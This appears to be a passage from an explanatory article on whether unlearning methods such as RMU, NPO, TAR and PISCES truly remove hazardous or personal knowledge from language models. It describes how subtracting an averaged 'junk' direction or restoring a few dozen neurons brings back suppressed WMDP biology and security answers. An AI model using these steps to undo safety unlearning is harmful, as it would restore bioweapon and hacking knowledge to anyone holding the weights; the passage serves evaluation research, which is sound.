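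Deeb and Roger's test retrains the model on some facts and asks it about others, so a developer who has only a person's name cannot run it on that person. The developer could still test the unlearning method on famous people, because facts about them are public and the model learned them in its original training. The retraining facts and the questions should be about different people, because facts about one person often imply one another. For example, the developer could make the model unlearn 50 people by name, retrain it on facts about 40 of them, and then ask it about the other ten.

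## Looking inside unlearned models

Relearning tests change the weights to bring knowledge back, but researchers can also examine what the model computes as it answers, without changing the weights. They train probes on its hidden states, compare the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer, or undo a small part of what unlearning changed and see whether the answers return.

### Why the WMDP probe found so little

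When Li and colleagues introduced RMU, they used a linear probe to check whether an unlearned model still held the answers to the WMDP questions. They trained the probe to predict the right option from the model's hidden states, then tested it on questions it had not seen. The probe did little better than guessing, though it should have found the answers if RMU had only stopped the model from giving answers it still computed internally.

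That doesn't prove the knowledge was removed, because knowledge is stored in the weights, and a probe reads only the hidden states that the model computes for a particular prompt. Suppose a model normally retrieves a fact about a virus in layer 15. If RMU scrambles the hidden states at layer 7, the retrieval fails and the fact doesn't appear in later layers. The probe then finds nothing, even if the weights that retrieve the fact are intact.

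Probes also have few examples to learn from. WMDP contains 1,273 biology questions, while each hidden state in Zephyr-7B has 4,096 coordinates. With more coordinates than examples, a linear probe can usually fit its training questions perfectly using coincidental patterns, so it may miss a weak signal that a larger dataset would reveal.

A probe can also score near chance when some knowledge remains. If it finds a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. An accuracy of 31% would mean that it still finds 8% of the answers.

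A successful probe also needs checking, because its accuracy may come from clues in how the options are worded. Running the same probe on a model that never learned the topic would show how much of that accuracy such clues could explain.

### Removing the vector that RMU adds

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* intervenes in the model as well as reading its hidden states. It compares Zephyr-7B with the RMU version that Li and colleagues published. On hazardous prompts, the two models' hidden states begin to differ dramatically at the start of layer 8, where RMU's loss acts. The RMU model's hidden states also have unusually large norms there. The paper concludes that RMU mostly works by adding a large "junk" vector whenever a hazardous topic comes up.

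To estimate the direction of this vector, they ran both models on a set of hazardous prompts and averaged the difference between the models' hidden states at the last token. They did this separately for biology and computer security, which gave two directions. Then they ran the RMU model again and subtracted the projection of its hidden states onto both directions at every layer. This requires no training, and anyone with the weights can edit them to make the same change permanent.

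Subtracting a hidden state's projection onto the junk direction can remove what RMU added. Suppose the original state is (2, 1) and RMU adds ten times the junk direction v = (0.6, 0.8), giving (8, 9). Subtracting the projection onto v turns both states into (0.8, −0.6), so the size of the added vector makes no difference. The only loss is the original state's component along v, which matters little in a space with thousands of dimensions.

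The treated model wrote coherently again, but it did not always give the original model's answers. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a certain drug, the original model named one, the RMU model produced almost nothing but line breaks, and the treated model replied fluently that no such mutation was known.

On the WMDP questions, the treatment recovered about 71% of the accuracy lost in biology and 45% of that lost in computer security. For Zephyr, using the scores that Li and colleagues reported, a recovery of this size would raise biology accuracy from 31% to about 54%, compared with 64% before unlearning. Computer security accuracy would rise from 28% to about 35%, compared with 44% before unlearning.

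Removing two directions cannot teach a model hundreds of facts, so the recovered answers must have depended on knowledge still in the weights. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to a deeper form of unlearning, but some of the disturbance may lie along directions that their averages missed.

Their own hypothesis concerns neurons, the individual coordinates of the expanded vector inside an MLP block. Each neuron has an activation, a number that depends on the text, and an output vector, which is one column of the down-projection. The block multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation and adds up the results. RMU's training changes the output vectors but not what activates the neurons.

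Suppose the junk direction is the first axis, and a neuron with an activation of 3 originally had the output vector (0, 1), so it contributed (0, 3). If RMU changes the output vector to (10, 0), the neuron contributes (30, 0). Subtracting the projection onto the first axis leaves (0, 0), not the original (0, 3). Neurons that used to help with biology questions may have lost their function this way. The researchers' preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive, and Deeb and Roger's experiments suggest that retraining can recover much of what is still missing.

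In a comment on the post, one of the WMDP researchers wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal. The researcher also explained that the WMDP paper had mainly considered attackers who can fine-tune a model through a company's service, where the company can apply unlearning afterwards. Such attackers cannot edit hidden states, unlike someone who downloads the weights.

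### Ranking the answers

A multiple-choice score can be low because the model no longer answers in the expected format. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) scores unlearned models on the WMDP biology questions in two ways, by the answer they write and by the probabilities behind it. The first score counts a reply in the wrong format as a random guess. Some unlearned models had low accuracy because of the format of their answers.

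The most extensive comparison of this kind comes from Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined published models that had been unlearned on WMDP's computer security topic and concluded that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". The figures below come from a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

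When the models had to choose between A, B, C and D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning.

This count may overstate the models' knowledge, because some of their earlier right answers were probably lucky guesses. Llama3-8B, for example, scores about 47% on these questions before unlearning. If it guesses at random whenever it lacks the answer, it gets 30% of the questions right from knowledge and another 18% by guessing, so more than a third of its right answers are lucky guesses. In practice, models' guesses favor options that sound plausible, and a model that had lost all its security knowledge might still favor the same options. If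 such a model repeated every lucky guess and chose at random on the other questions, it would rank the right answer first on 53% of the questions Llama3-8B answered correctly before unlearning. A model could therefore meet the "most questions" standard with very little knowledge left.

The interventions are better evidence. On security questions, unlearning had shifted the models' hidden states in a common direction. In models produced with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, Shone and Dunlap removed only this direction, which, as with RMU, adds no facts to the model. The share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

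These models had scored below half on the ranking test, so they were presumably among the nine that seemed to have forgotten more. A poor ranking, like a failed probe, can therefore result from a disruption while the model computes its answer.

Shone and Dunlap also looked for the neurons responsible. In several of the models they examined, which have about 460,000 neurons each, restoring a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

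This experiment is slightly harder to interpret than removing a direction, because restoring neurons puts part of the original model back. If the researchers chose new neurons for every question, those neurons could themselves contain the missing fact. That would be implausible if the same few dozen neurons restored answers to many unrelated questions, and the neurons would then be part of whatever was suppressing the answers.

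### Two ways of hiding an answer

In one of the two mechanisms the study distinguishes, text about computer security disrupts the model's computation, much as a trigger activates a backdoor. 新智元 reports that the methods that look most successful on the usual multiple-choice test work this way. Shone and Dunlap describe unlearning that generalises well as "backdoor"-like, which agrees with what Dang and colleagues proposed after finding that a single virus name could spoil the model's answers to unrelated questions.

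In the other, the model works out the answer partway through its layers and then suppresses it shortly before the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR have this effect. Some neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and up to several hundred times as active with TAR. If the increase also occurs on text unrelated to security, it may help explain why NPO and TAR did so much harm to free-form answers, as Fan and colleagues found.

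RMU's training objective and the experiment on Zephyr suggest that it is one of the methods that respond to the topic. It disturbs an early layer, mainly on hazardous text, and removing the added direction undoes much of its effect. CUT is probably an earlier version of RMU. If so, Shone and Dunlap's result for CUT confirms the finding on Zephyr.

The choice of test depends on where the disruption begins. A probe on the middle layers should find the answer if the model suppresses it only near the output. The probe is much less useful if the disruption begins in an early layer, because the model may never retrieve the answer. It then makes sense to remove the disruption before training the probe.

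Methods that push hidden states toward a refusal can have the same weakness. LUNAR's change to the weights lies almost entirely along one direction. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* used both the original and the edited weights to remove that direction, which restored all the forgotten answers about contracts.

Geometric Unlearning works only when its losses act on late layers, so it may well suppress answers near the output. A developer could test this without the original training data or any knowledge of facts about the person. The developer would ask the original and unlearned models the same questions about the person and average the difference between their hidden states at each layer. The developer would then remove the directions of these average differences from the unlearned model and check whether its answers match the original model's again. A match on specific details, such as dates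 and places, would be strong evidence that the knowledge had survived. If the answers did not match, the knowledge could still be there, since the model might be suppressing it along several directions.

### What losing a fact looks like

For comparison, in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap identified neurons that help a model recall particular facts and switched them off to remove those facts. For 15 of 18 facts, according to 新智元, they had to switch off between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost the fact.

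One of the facts was that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. Without the neurons involved, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, presumably because it still had the more general clues. A plausible wrong answer can thus be a sign that the model has lost the fact, although a model that suppresses the right answer may produce one too. Checking where the right answer ranks, and whether an intervention brings it back, helps to distinguish the two cases.

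The neurons that contribute to a fact generally represent concepts related to it, but many of them also contribute to other facts. In one Llama model, a single neuron makes the word "John" more likely when a question is about who wrote the fourth Gospel or about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Disabling this neuron to remove hacking knowledge would also affect the model's answer to the Bible question. Sondej and Yang had the same problem when an update meant to erase a model's knowledge of the capital of France also affected its knowledge of the capital of Spain.

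### Editing the features of a concept

Since neurons take part in many facts, some unlearning methods look for smaller units of meaning. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large collection of directions, called features. Only a few features may be active at a time, which encourages each one to stand for something recognisable. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

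An autoencoder approximates a hidden state h as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is the direction of a feature and each f is its strength, with most strengths equal to zero. Suppose a state consists of 3d₁ + 2d₂, and the second feature is active mainly on text about viruses. A developer can set its strength to zero, which leaves 3d₁, or to a negative value such as −4, which pushes the state away from the topic. Researchers call this clamping.

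Training an autoencoder takes a large amount of text, but any general text will do. Others have already published autoencoders for some models, including Google's Gemma 2. The developer can find a topic's features by comparing which features are active on proxy text with which are active on ordinary text. Neither step requires the data from which the model learned the topic.

Clamping a feature can degrade harmless answers, because related subjects share features. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) therefore clamps features only on some inputs. The paper reports fewer side effects than with RMU and a better score on its own measure, Alignment. Like GUARD-IT, clamping intervenes while the model is running, so it offers no protection once the weights are public.

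*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces PISCES, which uses an autoencoder to edit the weights instead. PISCES breaks down neurons' output vectors into features and removes those that represent the target concept. If a neuron's output vector is 3d₁ + 2d₂ and d₂ represents the concept, the edited vector is 3d₁. The neuron keeps its other functions, whereas RMU can turn the neuron's whole output toward junk. The paper reports that PISCES erases concepts more effectively than earlier methods, does less damage to other knowledge, and makes the erased knowledge harder to recover.

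Checking such an edit by looking for the deleted features with the same autoencoder would be circular, because those features will be absent even if the model represents the concept in another way. An autoencoder never rebuilds a hidden state perfectly, and the part it misses can contain information about the target. Relearning tests and probes trained independently of the autoencoder are better evidence. Editing MLP blocks can also miss knowledge in the token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token in the model.

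According to the PISCES paper, the method succeeds only if the autoencoder has coherent features for the concept. An autoencoder is likely to learn features for Harry Potter and guns, two of the paper's examples, because they come up so often in ordinary text. A private person may appear in only a few documents, so the autoencoder may have no feature for that person. The developer would then have to remove broader features, such as those for a profession or a home town, which would damage what the model knows about many other people.
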